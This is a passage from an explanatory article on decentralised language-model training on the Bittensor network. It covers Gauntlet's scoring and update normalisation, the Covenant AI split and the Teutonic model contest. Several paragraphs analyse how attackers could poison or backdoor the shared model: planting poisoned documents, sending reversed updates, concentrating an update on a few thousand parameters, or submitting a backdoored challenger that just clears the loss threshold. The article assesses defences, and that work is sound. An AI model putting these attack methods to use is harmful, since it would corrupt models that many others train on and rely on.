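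The run shows that paid strangers can train a usable large model together without anyone ruining it. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because nobody planted attackers and measured how many Gauntlet caught. Participants who own expensive hardware and earn tokens on the same network also have some reason to want the run to succeed. During training, Templar Research's *checkpoint one* mentioned "fortunately few spikes" in the loss and other measurements, which could result from either a good defence or an absence of attacks.

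Supplying the data makes accidental poisoning less likely, since participants don't bring biased labels or faulty records of their own. But the validator receives only updates and can't stop a participant from adding other text. One participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests would make up less than 4 percent of its data for a single round, and would hardly change a LossScore on ordinary text.

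### Scoring and normalising

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious participants, and that a single damaging update may arrive before the sender's score can fall. They rely mainly on normalising updates, a simple form of robust aggregation, to address the second risk. Like FedIF, the 1.2B run rescaled every update to the same length, but it did so before adding them up. An attacker whose update was 1,000 times as long as the others would still have only one fifteenth of the weight. The run then kept only the sign of each combined value and moved every parameter by the same small distance in that direction.

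Scoring could not have guarded against oversized updates in the 1.2B run. In the published algorithm, the validator keeps only the sign of each value in an update before it measures the loss. Multiplying an update by 1,000 changes none of the signs, so the oversized update gets the same LossScore as it would at normal length. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that badly scaled updates often receive poor loss scores.

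Normalising doesn't filter out an update that has a normal length but points the wrong way. Reversing one of 15 otherwise identical updates cancels one honest update and leaves 13/15 of the combined effect. The damage in one round is slight, but it would continue for as long as the attacker stayed in the top 15. A reversed update raises the loss, so scoring should keep ranking it last until the sender loses its place. Scoring also deals with copied, outdated and lazy updates, which can have a normal length too.

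Some attacks could get past both, because updates of equal length can have unequal influence on individual parameters. If 14 honest participants agree completely and each spreads an update of length 1 evenly over a million parameters, each parameter gets a total of 0.014 from them. An attacker who concentrates an update of the same length on 5,000 of those parameters can put slightly more than 0.014 on each and decide which direction it moves. Each parameter still moves by only one normal step per round, so the harm would depend on which parameters the attacker chose and how long it kept its place among the participants.

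The Covenant-72B team scaled updates relative to their median length instead. The median stays within the range of normal lengths as long as fewer than half of the contributors send oversized updates. With an average of 16.9 contributors, each has about 6 percent of the weight.

Neither paper reports a run that used normalising but picked participants at random, or one that used scoring without normalising. Lidin's team say that normalising didn't slow training in simulations where everyone cooperated, and that in practice it greatly reduced the impact of bad participants, but they give no figures. Tests of FedIF also suggest a protective effect, since most of its advantage against noisy clients disappeared without the scaling. It's quite possible that normalising protected the model and that scoring mainly kept participants working.

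### The network after the run

The group behind the run split within weeks of the report. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, of controlling it while claiming that nobody did. Both men co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. Dare said that Steeves had suspended rewards to the company's subnets, removed its right to moderate its own channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure it. The price of TAO, the network's main token, fell 15 percent in two hours.

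Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold tokens in the company's three subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales were small. He did not answer the broader charge about who controls Bittensor. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations.

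Participants could join the training without permission, but the network that paid them depended on a handful of people. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that one foundation runs the computers that maintain the blockchain, and that only a group of three, the Triumvirate, can upgrade it. Steeves's June 2026 roadmap sets a target of full decentralisation by around December 2027.

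Bittensor also changed its rules on ownership. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* describes a system that lets a subnet's owner lock up tokens for a fixed period to show commitment, and lets supporters lock up theirs too. One critic objected that disgruntled participants might use it to remove an owner. If participants could replace the person who sets the scoring rules, they could presumably also vote for easier rules. The network has remained active. In October 2026, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* reported 400 attendees at a Bittensor summit in Montreal, where the announcements included model training.

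Steeves, who had originally written Gauntlet, replaced it on Subnet 3 within days of the split. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, which is openly enthusiastic about the new project, quotes him as saying the old mechanism was "limited and won't work". He complained that it forced everyone onto the same hardware and left little room for improvement.

The replacement, Teutonic, is a contest between complete models. Participants may train the current best model, the "king", on any data and hardware they like and submit the result as a challenger. At the launch in April, the king's owner received all of the subnet's rewards. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the contest held from 2 June to 10 August. The evaluator measured both models' loss on the same passages and calculated a cautious lower estimate of the challenger's average advantage. The challenger won only if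 that estimate exceeded 0.0015. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels. If every challenger's true advantage had been exactly 0.0015, chance would have produced only about two wins at the default significance level of 0.001.

The resulting model has 8.6 billion parameters. According to its developers, it averages 62.3 percent on 11 tests, compared with 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced these figures. The 12 datasets used for the duels are undocumented, and dendriteholdings doesn't say whether anyone checked for test questions in the training data, which is a serious gap in a contest where participants choose their own data.

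The duel measures the marginal contribution of whoever joins last. It removes two of Gauntlet's weaknesses. A copy of the king wins nothing because it shows no improvement, and a model that is plainly worse on the test passages can't become king, so one destructive submission does no harm. But the rule is much harsher on honest participants. More than nine out of ten challenges failed, and they would have earned nothing under the April payment rule. A dethroned king would also stop earning, even though later models build on its work.

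It also drops the supplied data that made Covenant-72B a relatively safe test. A challenger submits an entire model trained on text that nobody else has seen. If that model contained a backdoor but lowered the loss on ordinary text by just over the threshold, it would win, and the next challengers would start from it.
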